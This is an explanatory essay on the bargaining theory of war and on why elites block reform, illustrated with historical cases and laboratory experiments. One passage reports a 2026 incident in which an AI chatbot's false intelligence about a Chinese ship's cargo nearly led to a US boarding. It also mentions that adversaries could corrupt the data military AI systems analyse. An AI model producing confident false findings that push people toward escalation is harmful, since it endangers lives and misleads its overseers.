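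A rising state can also share the sources of its strength or put them under outside control. In 1951 France, West Germany and four other countries placed their coal and steel industries under a common High Authority. This let West Germany grow richer without gaining sole control of the industries it would need for war. The Authority could impose fines but had no force of its own, so its main military value, in Chadefaux's account, was early warning. An older practice was to compensate rivals with land. Russian victories over Turkey from 1769 alarmed Austria, and the partition of Poland in 1772 kept the peace between Russia and Austria by giving Austria Polish territory to restore the balance.

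Chadefaux adds that the historical record probably understates how often such restraint works. A state that expects its neighbours to resist may never start a build-up, and historians then have no crisis or treaty to study.

The objection is strong, but it requires limits that last at least until the next round of bargaining. A state that can rebuild its forces in a few months offers only a few months of reassurance. Military experience and technical knowledge are even harder to give up. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because skill wins wars only when combined with men, money and equipment, which states can limit. That reply is less convincing for a technology that depends mainly on know-how and whose physical parts are cheap or easy to hide.

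Chadefaux also identifies several cases in which bargaining over power fails:

- Economic growth makes a country richer as well as stronger. China, for example, might refuse to slow its growth merely to reassure its neighbours.
- The rising state may care less about the future than its rival does. Peace requires it to pay now in return for gains later, and an impatient government may not think this worthwhile.
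- A state that disarms to reassure one neighbour becomes weaker against all the others. If it has more to lose to them, it may prefer to fight the neighbour it was trying to reassure.
- Leaders may face a backlash at home. In 1930 the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi signed a naval limitation agreement that many in the army and on the right regarded as treason, and he became the target of an assassination attempt the same year. A successor can also abandon the agreement.

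Domestic rivalry can also create a commitment problem. In another of Powell's models, the ruling faction may reject a settlement that would benefit the whole country. Suppose a settlement is worth 0.6 to the country and a war 0.5 on average, and whoever holds office takes 80% of the gains. If the ruling faction has an even chance of keeping office after a settlement but a 90% chance after a victory, it can expect 0.30 from the settlement and 0.37 from the war. The opposition would benefit from paying the ruling faction the difference to secure peace, but it would have no reason to pay once in office.

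Outside enforcement is most useful between parties weaker than the enforcer. Rebels who settle a civil war usually have to disarm, so the settlement itself shifts power to the government. A foreign army can protect the rebels while it stays, but great powers have no stronger state to protect them.

### Hidden programmes

Debs and Monteiro (2014) raise a different objection in *Known Unknowns*. They argue that most large, rapid power shifts come from deliberate military investment, not economic growth. A state can decide against an investment if it expects an attack in response. When its rivals can see perfectly whether it is investing, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace prevails. Monteiro argues in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that preventive war in such cases requires uncertainty about the investment decision.

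The two-period example illustrates this with one change. The stronger state now wins with probability 0.8 in both periods unless its rival spends 0.2 on a weapons programme, which would cut that probability to 0.2 in the second period. If the stronger state can see the programme, it attacks before the weapons are ready, and the rival ends up with 0.1 (0.3 minus the 0.2 it spent). The rival can have 0.5 if it stays unarmed, so it doesn't arm.

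If the programme is secret and the stronger state trusts its rival, the rival gains by arming. It accepts 0.2 in the first period and takes 0.9 in the second, which leaves it with 0.9 after the cost of the weapons. The stronger state knows this, so it cannot assume that its rival is unarmed. If it puts the chance of a secret programme above one-third, it does better to attack, even if its rival offers the entire first-period prize, so it might attack while 60% sure that there is no programme.

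Debs and Monteiro's argument, which they have applied to the Iraq War, explains how a state can fight a preventive war against a rival that isn't arming. It also brings private information back into the theory, because the danger created by the rival's inability to commit to not arming turns into war through uncertainty about what the rival is doing. Baliga and Sjöström note that a more patient rival is harder to trust in this model, because the weapons bring a lasting gain for a one-time development cost.

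Even an unarmed state may refuse inspections, which seem the obvious remedy. In an earlier model by Baliga and Sjöström, a state doesn't know whether its rival wants security or the state's oil fields. Proof that the state has no weapons would reassure a rival that wants security but invite an attack from one that wants the oil, so it may be safest to leave its rival uncertain.

Transparency also helps less when power shifts because of economic growth, since inspectors can measure growth but governments can't easily stop it. Uncertainty may help to keep the peace in such cases. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that must estimate future power from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but less often than in models where states know exactly how power will shift. A declining state has less reason to fight now if it isn't sure how far it will fall.

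### Arming instead of attacking

The declining state in these examples can only attack or accept its decline. In practice it can often prevent the shift by building up its own forces, so an arms race could replace a preventive war. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that Debs and Monteiro's model leaves out the option of a buildup.

But an arms race costs money every year, and Powell shows that this cost can become a reason to fight even if the balance of power never changes. Suppose two states each spend 8% of their combined resources on deterring the other, and a war would permanently destroy 10% of those resources. The winner would no longer need to arm. If both states care enough about the future, at least one prefers war, because deterrence uses up 16% every year. In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost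 of an indefinite deterrent "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government".

An agreement to spend less on arms would save both sides money. If the rivalry has no fixed end, each side may keep to it because it expects the other to match any build-up. This works only if a state that cheats cannot win a war before its rival can rearm.

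## The view that leaders, false beliefs and sacred stakes cause war

Bargaining theory usually treats a state as a single person who suffers the losses from any war, judges the odds sensibly and will trade anything for enough in return. Many critics think this leaves out the main causes of war. Of Blattman's five causes, uncertainty and commitment problems fit the theory well, but the other three fit less easily. "Unchecked interests" are the gains leaders make from wars in which other people suffer the losses. "Intangible incentives" are things people value for their own sake, such as revenge, honour and ideology. "Misperceptions" are false beliefs about the enemy or the likely course of a war.

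Fearon deliberately set these causes aside. In a footnote he calls the gap between leaders and the people who suffer from war "very important empirically", but he wanted to explain what could make rational states fight even if each acted as one person. Much of the dispute is therefore about how often each cause leads to war.

### Leaders who do not pay for war

Leaders who order a war rarely fight in it, and they may keep their wealth and position while soldiers and taxpayers bear the losses. On this view, a leader who escapes those losses will start wars that the country as a whole would refuse.

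In the basic example, A wins with probability 0.6, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and both prefer any deal that gives A a share between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. If A's ruler bears none of the losses, the smallest share the ruler will accept rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and deals between 0.6 and 0.7 remain. If B's ruler also bears none, B will concede no more than 0.6, which leaves exactly one deal. The two rulers could easily fail to agree on it, but bearing no losses gives neither a reason to reject it.

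The bargaining range vanishes only if a ruler gains from the fighting itself, for example through plunder, emergency powers or a longer stay in office. If war brings A's ruler a private gain of 0.15, the ruler will accept no less than 0.75, but B will concede at most 0.7. If the ruler also bore A's cost of war, 0.1, the minimum would fall to 0.65 and a deal would be possible.

The economists Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli call a leader politically biased if the leader's share of the gains from war is larger than their share of the losses. In their 2007 model, two unbiased leaders can always find a payment that prevents war if the treaty is enforceable. If the bias is strong enough, no payment can prevent war. Suppose A already holds 0.6 of the prize, and its ruler would share fully in a victory but could escape the losses of a defeat by retiring abroad. The ruler sees a 0.6 chance of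 gaining another 0.4 and no risk of loss, and so expects to gain 0.24 from war. To prevent war, B would have to raise A's share to 0.84, which is far more than B will concede.

Jackson and Morelli also find that a country may benefit from a biased leader. If B makes the offers, A gets 0.6 with a ruler who ignores the costs of war, but only 0.5 with an unbiased ruler. Voters may therefore prefer a leader who is more willing to fight than they are, although this raises the risk of war if the other country does the same.

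Bargaining theorists have mostly responded by adding these leaders to their theory. Lake and Wan (2025) report in *Paradigm Shift* that many scholars now explain apparently irrational wars by the incentives of decision-makers, including leaders and the elites who advise them. In these explanations, the leader still bargains rationally but stands to gain and lose different things from the country.

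A bargaining theorist could also ask why nobody compensates the ruler for keeping the peace. In the example where the ruler's private gain from war is 0.15, war destroys 0.2, so there is enough to cover that gain. B could concede 0.68 and A's citizens could give the ruler a benefit worth 0.08. The ruler would then have 0.76, the citizens 0.60 and B 0.32. All three would do better than in a war. One likely obstacle is a commitment problem. A ruler who fears prison after leaving office may not trust a promise of immunity, because a later government could break it.

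Democracies rarely fight each other, which seems to support the critics, since voters who bear the burden of a war can punish the leader who started it. But Lake and Wan describe another explanation, that open political systems give rivals better information about what a democracy will fight for. Both mechanisms could operate at once, so the peace between democracies doesn't by itself show that accountable leaders are the cause.

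### False beliefs about who would win

A war can also start because at least one side is wrong about its chances. Suppose each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the stakes by fighting. A believes it would win with probability 0.8, while B believes A would win with probability 0.5. A needs at least 0.7 of the stakes and B offers at most 0.6, so they fight. If A's estimate were 0.65 and B's 0.55, any deal giving A between 0.55 and 0.65 would satisfy both. A deal becomes impossible only when A's estimate exceeds B's by more than their combined losses from fighting, here 0.2. Two governments that expect a short war with small losses can therefore end up fighting even if they disagree only slightly about who would win.

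Fearon gives three possible sources of such disagreement:

- Leaders may come to believe nationalist claims that their own soldiers are braver than the enemy's.
- Analysts in different countries may draw different conclusions from the same facts about weapons and tactics, because war is so complex.
- One government may know something that the other doesn't.

Only the last of these meets the standard of rationality that Fearon takes from the game theorist John Harsanyi, under which the same information must lead to the same beliefs. In a related result, Robert Aumann showed that rational people can't "agree to disagree". If each knows the other's estimate and knows the other is rational, their estimates must match, because each would treat the other's as evidence.

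The political scientist Jonathan Kirshner rejects this standard. Equally competent and well-informed experts often disagree about uncertain events, and wars are among the hardest events to predict. Kirshner concludes that two rational governments can both expect to do well in a war even if neither has secret information.

This could happen with a new weapon. Suppose neither side has hidden anything and both know exactly how A's weapon is built, but no army has used it in battle. They agree that A would win with probability 0.9 if it works and 0.4 if it fails. A's staff think there is an 80% chance that it will work, and B's staff think there is a 20% chance. A then puts its chance of victory at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and B puts it at 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. These are the two estimates that led to war above.

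Aumann's result doesn't exclude this case, because it assumes that both sides held the same beliefs before they saw any evidence. General staffs with different histories and training may not have started with the same beliefs. Fearon finds disagreements of this kind "entirely plausible" but attributes them to bounded rationality, people's limited ability to reason through complex problems. The dispute is therefore partly about how strictly to define "rational".

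The cause of the disagreement still matters for anyone trying to prevent a war. If the cause is secrets, credible disclosure will bring the two sides' estimates together. If the two sides judge the same facts differently, one can show the other every blueprint and the gap will remain until a convincing test or a battle closes it. Kirshner's position seems strongest for new technologies, which have little track record to learn from. Research on lawsuits has moved towards Fearon's view. Early studies explained costly trials by the parties' different expectations of the verdict, and later ones traced those differences to private information about the strength of each case.

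Lake and Wan regard doubts about leaders' rationality as the main challenge to bargaining theory. Some theorists have responded by building flawed judgement into their models. Such a model can show how large an error must be to prevent a deal, but explaining why the leaders made the error requires psychology or history.

### Stakes that people will not divide

Some disputes seem to be over things that can't be divided. The political scientist Ron Hassner argues that conflicts over sacred places can't be settled by compromise, because each side will accept only complete victory. Sovereignty can also look indivisible, since two governments can't both have the final say over the same territory.

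If the whole of a holy site must go to either A or B, neither outcome lies between 0.5 and 0.7. Each side would rather fight than let the other have the whole site.

Fearon answers that the parties can usually add something else to the deal. A could take the site and give B money or other land worth 0.4, which would leave them with 0.6 and 0.4. Baliga and Sjöström cite Carthage, which avoided a war with Rome in 238 BC by handing over Sardinia and 1,200 talents. The parties could also take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts among families and avoid internal wars.

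States seldom share or trade a stake that seems indivisible, and Fearon looks for the reason in domestic politics. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 arose from a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. The two candidates could in principle have alternated, but this would have broken too many conventions to be workable inside Spain. European princes once bought, sold and partitioned land freely, but nationalism made such trades much harder for later leaders. Even sovereignty can sometimes be divided, as when France and West Germany put their coal and steel under a common authority.

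Research on territorial disputes gives some support to the idea that people make a stake indivisible. Powell cites work by Stacie Goddard, who argues that the way parties justify their claims to territory while they bargain makes it seem indivisible. Hassner similarly finds that the longer a dispute over a territory lasts, the more people see the territory as indivisible. If so, delay does harm beyond the damage of the confrontation itself, because a compromise that was acceptable at the start may later look like a betrayal.

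Powell's own answer is the weighted coin toss, which fails only if the loser won't honour it. A toss that gave A the site with probability 0.6 would be better than war for both sides, but if A lost the toss, it could still expect 0.5 from attacking. Powell extends the argument to leaders who enjoy gambling, whom Fearon's original account treated as an exception. Even they should prefer a coin toss to a war with the same odds, because the toss destroys nothing.

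This answer works better for a throne or a strategic island than for a holy site. Baliga and Sjöström point out that pride and ideology can also rule out a coin toss. Believers may consider it worse to gamble with a shrine than to lose it in battle, and a movement that wants revenge may value the fight itself. If A's people bear the full cost of war but value avenging an earlier defeat at 0.25, their minimum rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and no deal can satisfy both sides. Fearon's result explicitly excludes states that enjoy fighting for its own sake. Such a war is not a bargaining failure, and explaining it requires explaining why people valued the fight.

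### The dispute over Iraq

The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 has become a test of the standard theory's limits. Lake (2010), in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, accepts that Iraq could not credibly promise to stay disarmed, but argues that factors outside the theory made this problem insoluble. The Bush administration already believed that Saddam Hussein was uniquely evil, so it gave little credence to assurances from Baghdad. Saddam also had several audiences and could not send each of them an accurate signal. For example, evidence of weakness that reassured Washington might have encouraged Iraq's enemies in the region.

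Lake gives hidden information a small role. The two governments misjudged each other, but in Lake's view they deceived themselves and failed to use the information available to them. Lake also faults the theory for ignoring domestic interest groups and the cost of governing Iraq after the war, and calls for a new behavioural theory of war.

A government that ignores the cost of occupying a defeated country can start a war it should have avoided. In the two-period example of shifting power, the declining state attacks because fighting is worth 1.5 to it and waiting at most 1.1. If it also had to spend 0.6 on governing the defeated country, fighting would be worth only 0.9. Waiting could still bring it 1.0, even though a later threat to fight would no longer be credible.

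Debs and Monteiro, in *Debs Monteiro v Lake debate on Iraq War*, reply that a strictly rational account can explain the invasion. Their model of secret arming allows for an attack on a rival that is probably unarmed, so the absence of weapons in Iraq does not prove that American leaders were irrational. Their rationality depends on whether the leaders' estimate was reasonable given the evidence they had, which Lake disputes when he charges them with self-delusion.

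In a response on the blog Duck of Minerva, Lake welcomes the model as a useful addition to bargaining theory. But in a passage quoted by Washington Monthly, he objects that a rational model which predicts preventive war isn't necessarily "the right model". The magazine adds that the model does not clearly explain the occupation, although occupying and democratising Iraq was part of the plan from the outset. In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, Debs and Monteiro concede that their account is incomplete and say that no useful theory could capture every feature of a war.

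The two accounts are partly compatible. Uncertainty about Iraqi weapons gave the United States a possible reason for preventive war, and fixed beliefs about Saddam could have made the danger look larger and the alternatives worse. Lake's argument is stronger on the occupation, because the likely cost of occupying Iraq did not depend on any Iraqi secret.

### The Chinese ship in 2026

A false belief nearly led to a clash between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship.

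The Indian Express's *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that a Special Operations Command analyst gave a chatbot classified signals intelligence and open-source information, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components, and the analyst used AI again to write a report on the finding. Aircraft were already in the air and troops were preparing to board when officials re-examined the intelligence and called off the operation.

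The account rests on four anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) quotes one of them as saying that the report "almost started a war", and notes that CNN did not specify the actual cargo or the ship's destination. Three senators have since asked for inspectors general to investigate, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*.

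Misperception explains the incident best. Neither country had overestimated its military strength, and there is no sign that China had bluffed or that any American leader stood to gain from a clash. Hidden information also contributed, because the United States could not see into the hold and had little reason to trust a Chinese denial. That alone would have left American officials uncertain, but the report made them confident of something false. A state that fears a rival's weapons programme may attack once its estimate of the danger is high enough.

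Boarding the ship would not have made war inevitable, since both governments would still have had strong reasons to settle. But a clash can make it harder for them to back down. Baliga and Sjöström recall that British and French forces fought in the Ohio valley in the 1750s because of local decisions that neither government had foreseen. The two governments had not wanted a war, but they found it impossible to back down.

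Biddle (2026) stresses in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the chatbot in the Chinese case misled people who were directly supervising it, though other officials caught the mistake in time. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* warns that an adversary could deliberately cause similar errors by corrupting the data that military AI systems analyse. An adversary who meant only to mislead a targeting system could then set off an unintended escalation.

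## The view that reform fails because losers cannot trust promised compensation

The winners from a new technology or reform could often afford to compensate the losers, yet some countries resist such changes for decades. In 1850 the United States had 14,518 km of railway and Britain had 9,797 km, while the Russian Empire had 501 km. The economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* that rulers block such changes when they expect to lose power as a result. A ruler who has lost power can't enforce a promise of compensation, so obstructing the change is safer. The same commitment problem arises between states.

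### When rulers block change

A more familiar explanation is that people block a technology when it would cut their incomes. Acemoglu and Robinson see two problems with it. People without political power can rarely stop a technology, as the Luddites found when they fought new weaving machines. Those with power can usually tax the technology as well, and may gain more that way than by blocking it. They have a reason to block it only if it also threatens their hold on power.

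In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a ruler owns the only business that makes some good, and a rival has a better way of making it. The ruler can pay a cost *C* to keep the rival out. In simplified notation, the ruler does so if

(*q* − *s*)*T* + *P* − *sR* > *C*.

Here *q* is the ruler's chance of keeping office after blocking the rival, and *s* is the chance after letting the rival in. *T* is what the ruler can extract from citizens while in office, *P* is the profit from the old business, and *R* is the tax the ruler could collect from the new one.

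Suppose *T* is 5, *P* is 2, *R* is 3 and blocking costs 0.5. A ruler who is sure of keeping office either way lets the rival in, because taxing the new business brings in more than running the old one. But if letting the rival in cuts the ruler's chance of keeping office from 0.9 to 0.5, the ruler blocks the rival, because blocking is worth 6 on average and letting the rival in is worth only 4.

Everyone else would gain more than 2 from the change, through cheaper goods and lower payments to the ruler, so they could afford to make up the ruler's loss. But if they paid in advance, the ruler could take the money and block the change anyway, and if they promised to pay later, the ruler might be out of office when the payment fell due.

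Insecurity alone doesn't lead rulers to block change. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) argues that rulers are unlikely to block change if they are firmly entrenched or if political competition is strong. Suppose office is worth 1 to a ruler, or 1.2 if the country adopts a new technology, and a ruler who loses office gets nothing.

| Ruler's position | Chance of keeping office: block / allow | Expected income: block / allow | Choice |
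|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenched | 98% / 95% | 0.98 / 1.14 | Allow |
| Partly secure | 80% / 50% | 0.80 / 0.60 | Block |
| Strong competition | 30% / 30% | 0.30 / 0.36 | Allow |

Rulers gain from blocking the change when they are fairly safe under the old system but would be much less safe under the new one. Entrenched rulers have little to fear from the change, and rulers who face strong competition can't stay in office by stopping it.

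Acemoglu and Robinson use this argument to explain the railway figures. Landowners dominated politics across Europe when industrialisation began, and they stood to lose income as workers left for the towns. In Britain they expected to keep their power, partly through the House of Lords, and did little to resist. German landowners allied with the industrialists and later obtained tariffs on imported food, so they could arrange their own compensation. The rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary had a narrower base of support and more feudal privileges to lose. They feared that industry would bring political change, and the Habsburg authorities came to believe that railways would spread revolution. Russia changed course only after its defeat in the Crimean War of 1853–56 showed that its backwardness had left it vulnerable.

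The comparison is only suggestive. Acemoglu and Robinson call their account of the differences between the four countries speculative, and a poor, thinly populated empire would probably have built fewer railways under any government.

Elites sometimes have options besides accepting a technology or stopping it. In *Nobel Lecture*, Acemoglu (2025) treats the choice among technologies as another way of deciding who gets what, alongside taxes and transfers. A threatened elite might therefore accept a version of a technology that keeps the elite in control.

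### When the poor distrust their rulers

People who might overthrow their rulers can also distrust the rulers' promises to buy them off. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) model a rich elite that holds all political power and a poor majority that can revolt only at certain moments, perhaps because it is seldom organised. The elite can offer money at such a moment, but it has no reason to keep paying once the danger has passed.

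Suppose the poor are strong enough to revolt now and expect to be that strong again in one period out of five. A revolt would destroy much of the country's wealth but would still give the poor 0.3 a period for ten periods, or 3.0 in all. The rulers can pay the poor at most 0.6 in any period, because the rich would move their wealth out of reach of higher taxes, and they pay only when threatened. The poor can therefore count on 0.6 now and an average of 0.12 in each of the next nine periods:

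0.6 + 9 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.68.

This is well short of 3.0, so the poor revolt even if the rulers pay all they can. Voting rights worth 0.35 a period would bring the poor 3.5 and prevent the revolt. In a moment of danger, votes bring the poor less than the rulers' payments do, but they continue to benefit the poor after the danger has passed.

The rulers would rather promise the poor 0.31 a period than extend the vote, because they would keep their power and save 0.4. The poor would get 3.1, which is still more than a revolt would bring, but they have no reason to believe the promise.

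In the model, if the poor could threaten revolt in half of all periods, the rulers' payments would be worth 3.3 and they would not need to extend the vote. A well-organised opposition may therefore win generous benefits but less political power than a weaker one. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state in the nineteenth century while Britain and France extended the franchise. All German men over 25 could vote after 1870, which weakens the contrast, but landlords controlled voting in the countryside and parliament couldn't appoint ministers.

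A lasting transfer can be economic rather than political. South Korea redistributed half its farmland in a 1949 reform, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter between 1949 and 1953. Both governments feared communist unrest, and neither country became a democracy until much later. Land served the same purpose as votes did in the example, because it kept producing an income after the threat had faded.

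The argument holds only if the elite cannot take the new rights back. In France it could. The country introduced universal male suffrage in 1849, but new restrictions took the vote from 2.8 million men the next year, and Louis Napoleon seized power in a coup in 1851.

### Britain's Reform Act of 1832

Before 1832 at most 3% of the English population could vote, and many growing industrial cities did not have their own members of parliament. The Whigs, an aristocratic party that favoured limited reform, formed a government in November 1830. Their reform bill passed the House of Commons in March 1831 by 302 votes to 301. The prime minister, Earl Grey, then called an election that amounted to a referendum on the bill. Grey opposed universal suffrage and told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow".

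Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested whether fear of revolt helped the Whigs to win. Between the elections of 1830 and 1831, farm labourers in much of England attacked farms and threshing machines in the Swing riots. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many took place within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies. They compared these counts with the share of seats that reformers won in 1831, allowing for each constituency's earlier support for the Whigs and for reform.

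Each additional riot nearby raised the reformers' share of seats by 0.47 percentage points. Their share was 5.2 points higher in the quarter of constituencies with the most riots (at least 12 each) than in the quarter with the fewest (at most one). The reformers' overall share rose from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831. Aidt and Franck say the riots explain about half of this increase, although 5.2 points is closer to two-fifths of it.

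Aidt and Franck found that the riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, held before most of them took place, which suggests that the riots had not simply broken out where reform was already popular. Riots 50 to 75 km away had no measurable effect. Aidt and Franck also estimated the effect of the riots using each constituency's distance by road from Sevenoaks in Kent, where the unrest began, because the riots had spread along the main roads. This method gave effects large enough to account for the whole swing. The smaller estimates are easier to believe, because the larger ones would mean that neither the Whigs' campaign nor anything else contributed to the swing.

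This is good evidence that nearby violence made voters and the landowners who controlled many seats more willing to accept reform, but it is weaker evidence for the theory of commitment. The rioting labourers did not get the vote in 1832, and the electorate grew only from 2–3% of the population to 4–6%. In Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model, extending the vote has no value as a promise to the poor if they remain a minority of voters. Reform may instead have worked by satisfying middle-class property owners who might otherwise have joined forces with radicals and the poor.

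Historians also disagree about how much fear mattered to politicians. The Whigs had favoured limited reform long before the riots, and they expected the new voters to support them. Aidt and Franck (2019) later studied the one-vote majority of March 1831 in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* and found that urban violence had some influence on members of parliament but rural violence did not. They also found that peaceful agitation was important and that some members supported the bill because their counties would gain seats. But Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that threats of revolution also led to reform in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa.

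The House of Lords rejected the bill in 1831 but gave way the next year, after riots in the cities and a promise from the king to create enough new lords to pass it. By yielding, the Tory lords lost the fight over the Commons but kept their majority in the upper house, and with it a veto to protect their interests.

### Paid abolition in the British Empire

The reformed Parliament voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of the British Empire. Reform had eliminated many of the small boroughs that slave owners had used to enter the Commons, so the owners had less power to block abolition. Parliament voted £20 million in compensation to the owners and gave the enslaved people nothing. The sum was about 40% of the government's annual spending and a little under half the assessed value of the roughly 800,000 people held in slavery.

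The government borrowed most of this money and paid the owners within a few years, so they did not have to trust later parliaments for it. But Parliament had also promised them up to six more years of forced labour, under a system it called apprenticeship. Campaigners attacked the system as slavery under another name, and the colonial legislatures ended it in 1838, two years early.

Caribbean planters had a reason besides trust to settle peacefully. They depended on British troops to protect them from slave revolts, and a revolt in Jamaica at the end of 1831 had involved tens of thousands of people. The planters could hardly fight Britain without losing that protection.

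Historians disagree about why Britain was willing to abolish slavery. Eric Williams argued that the sugar colonies had lost their economic importance to Britain, which would have made abolition cheap. Seymour Drescher replied that slavery was still profitable and gave more weight to the mass campaign against it. If Drescher is right, the settlement is stronger evidence that a government can buy out a valuable interest.

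### The failure of compensation in the United States

The American Civil War looks like a clear bargaining failure if judged only by its cost to the two sides. The economic historian Claudia Goldin put the market value of everyone enslaved in 1860 at about $2.7 billion. Goldin and Frank Lewis later estimated the direct cost of the war at about $6.6 billion, more than twice as much. In principle, the free states could have bought every enslaved person's freedom and saved both money and hundreds of thousands of lives.

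But $2.7 billion was more than 40 times what the federal government spent in 1860. The government could not have paid such a sum at once, as Britain had largely done. It would have had to issue bonds or free people gradually over decades, and either plan would have left slaveholders dependent on future Congresses.

The political scientist Barry Weingast argues that slaveholders had long relied on the Senate for protection. Each state has two senators, so the South could veto any law against slavery as long as there were as many slave states as free ones. Congress preserved this balance for decades by admitting free and slave states in pairs. California's admission in 1850 gave the free states a majority of 16 to 15, and by 1860 it was 18 to 15. Slaveholders could no longer count on a veto, and in November 1860 Abraham Lincoln won the presidency without carrying any slave state.

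In early 1861 Congress tried to reassure the South with a promise, approving a constitutional amendment that would have barred Congress from ever abolishing slavery in the states. Seven states had already declared that they were leaving the Union, and none came back.

During the Civil War, Lincoln offered compensation to the slave states that had stayed in the Union if they would abolish slavery. He calculated that 87 days of war spending would pay for every enslaved person in those states and the capital. Most of their congressmen refused in July 1862, complaining among other things that Congress had passed a resolution but provided no money. Congress did provide the money in Washington, which it governed directly, and about 3,000 people there gained their freedom that year.

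Many historians doubt that distrust was the main obstacle. Southern leaders defended slavery as the basis of their society, and many abolitionists thought it wrong to pay slaveholders anything. The federal government made no serious offer before the war, so nobody knows what price the South would have accepted. Weingast's account is also open to question, because the South kept great influence over the presidency and the Supreme Court throughout the 1850s. Michael Holt puts more weight on the collapse of the old party system, which had contained the sectional dispute.

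### Russia's emancipation of the serfs

Russian nobles had shown that they could punish a tsar who threatened their privileges. Paul I died in a palace coup in 1801, partly because he had decreed a minimum allotment of land for serfs. After the Crimean War, Alexander II told the Moscow nobility that it was better to end serfdom from above than to wait for it to end from below.

The reform of 1861 gave serfs their personal freedom at once but left much of the land settlement to their former owners. Peasants could take a quarter of the maximum allotment for free. If they wanted more and the landowner agreed to sell, they had to repay the state over 49 years. Landowners also drew up the charters that fixed each side's land and obligations. Peasants had not signed about half of the 73,195 charters in effect by the start of 1863.

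Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen (2015), in *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?*, examined 3,615 peasant disturbances in 45 provinces from 1851 to 1871. They compared serfs with peasants on state land, whom the reform did not directly affect. Refusals to work, pay or accept the terms of liberation rose by 720% among former serfs in 1861–62, compared with the previous decade, but fell slightly among the other peasants. The army used more than 80 regiments to restore order.

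The records come from Soviet historians who were looking for signs of revolution, and officials reported on peasant affairs more often from 1858 to 1863. Comparing the two groups removes any bias that affected both equally. When Finkel and colleagues compared 1861–62 only with 1858–60, the increase was still about 270%.

Finkel and colleagues argue that a lack of commitment did not cause this unrest. The charters would fix property rights for years, which made their terms worth fighting over. Peasants had expected free land, but the nobles used their control of the process to give them much less. Unrest over the reform was greatest where the soil was fertile and where village communes made organising easier.

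Finkel and Gehlbach, in *The Tocqueville Paradox*, turn this into a general theory. People treat a promised reform as a contract and rebel when local officials or landowners with a stake in the old order deliver less than was promised. A more ambitious reform may bring more real change and still make rebellion more likely, because it raises expectations further. A government can therefore provoke the people a reform was meant to help, even if it wins over those who lose from it.

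### What separated the settlements from the violence

In the peaceful cases, the losers either were compensated quickly or kept enough power to protect themselves. British slave owners got their money within a few years, and British landowners kept control of the House of Lords. Russian nobles, who had the state's money and control over the charters, did not rebel. Southern slaveholders, by contrast, were losing their veto and would have had to wait decades for full payment. Russian peasants had little say over terms that would bind them for years.

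Four cases can't show that trust explains the different outcomes, because the parties also differed in their ability to fight. The American South could raise an army, while Caribbean planters could not. The planters might have rejected £20 million in compensation if they had been able to defend themselves without British troops.

A comparison within Russia avoids some of these problems. In *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2018) studied the local assemblies that Russia created after emancipation. Peasants received fewer seats in districts where unrest had been more frequent. This fits the franchise model's surprising prediction that groups that can often threaten revolt are less likely to gain political power, and it contradicts many rival theories. But they also found that later spending did not follow the pattern that the model's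 commitment mechanism implies, so the model may correctly predict which groups gain power but give the wrong reason.

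## What experiments and the record of past wars show

Historical cases rarely isolate a single cause, because the countries that settled and the countries that fought usually differed in several ways. A laboratory experiment can change one feature of a bargain and keep the rest the same, but the players are usually students with only a few dollars at stake.

### Laboratory bargains

Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, designed laboratory experiments to separate the effects of private information from those of the commitment problem. Players fought much more often when they faced a commitment problem. When power was about to shift, private information made no significant difference to how often they fought.

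This favours the commitment problem, but it was a narrow test of private information. The players in that comparison already had a reason to fight, so private information may have done little to make fighting more likely. It could still cause fights when the balance of power is stable, the situation most models of it describe.

Quek also examined Japan's decision to start the Pacific War in 1941 and found that it fitted the experimental result. Japan is a favourable case for the theory, since the American oil embargo was eroding its strength month by month. The case suggests that the mechanism operates outside the laboratory, but a single case can't show how often it does.

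In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley tested the prediction that a longer shared future can make a fight more likely when power is shifting, because the declining side has more to lose by waiting. In many games the opposite is true, because players who expect to meet again can punish cheating.

In 2009, 72 students played a bargaining game in pairs. In each period, player A offered player B a share of a prize worth 1. If B rejected the offer, they fought. Fighting cost each player 0.2, and the winner took the whole prize in that period and every later one. A's chance of winning was 0.3 in the first period and 0.7 after that. The chance that the game would continue after each period was 0.3 for half the students (the short game) and 0.7 for the other half (the long game).

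In the long game, fighting at once was worth 2.13 to B on average. Waiting was worth at most 1.56, even if A handed over the entire first prize, because A would offer only 0.24 in later periods. B should therefore have rejected every first offer. In the short game, fighting was worth only 0.80, and a first offer of about 0.73 should have been enough to prevent a fight.

Each student played every other student in the session, then all played a second series. The table shows the share of first offers that B rejected.

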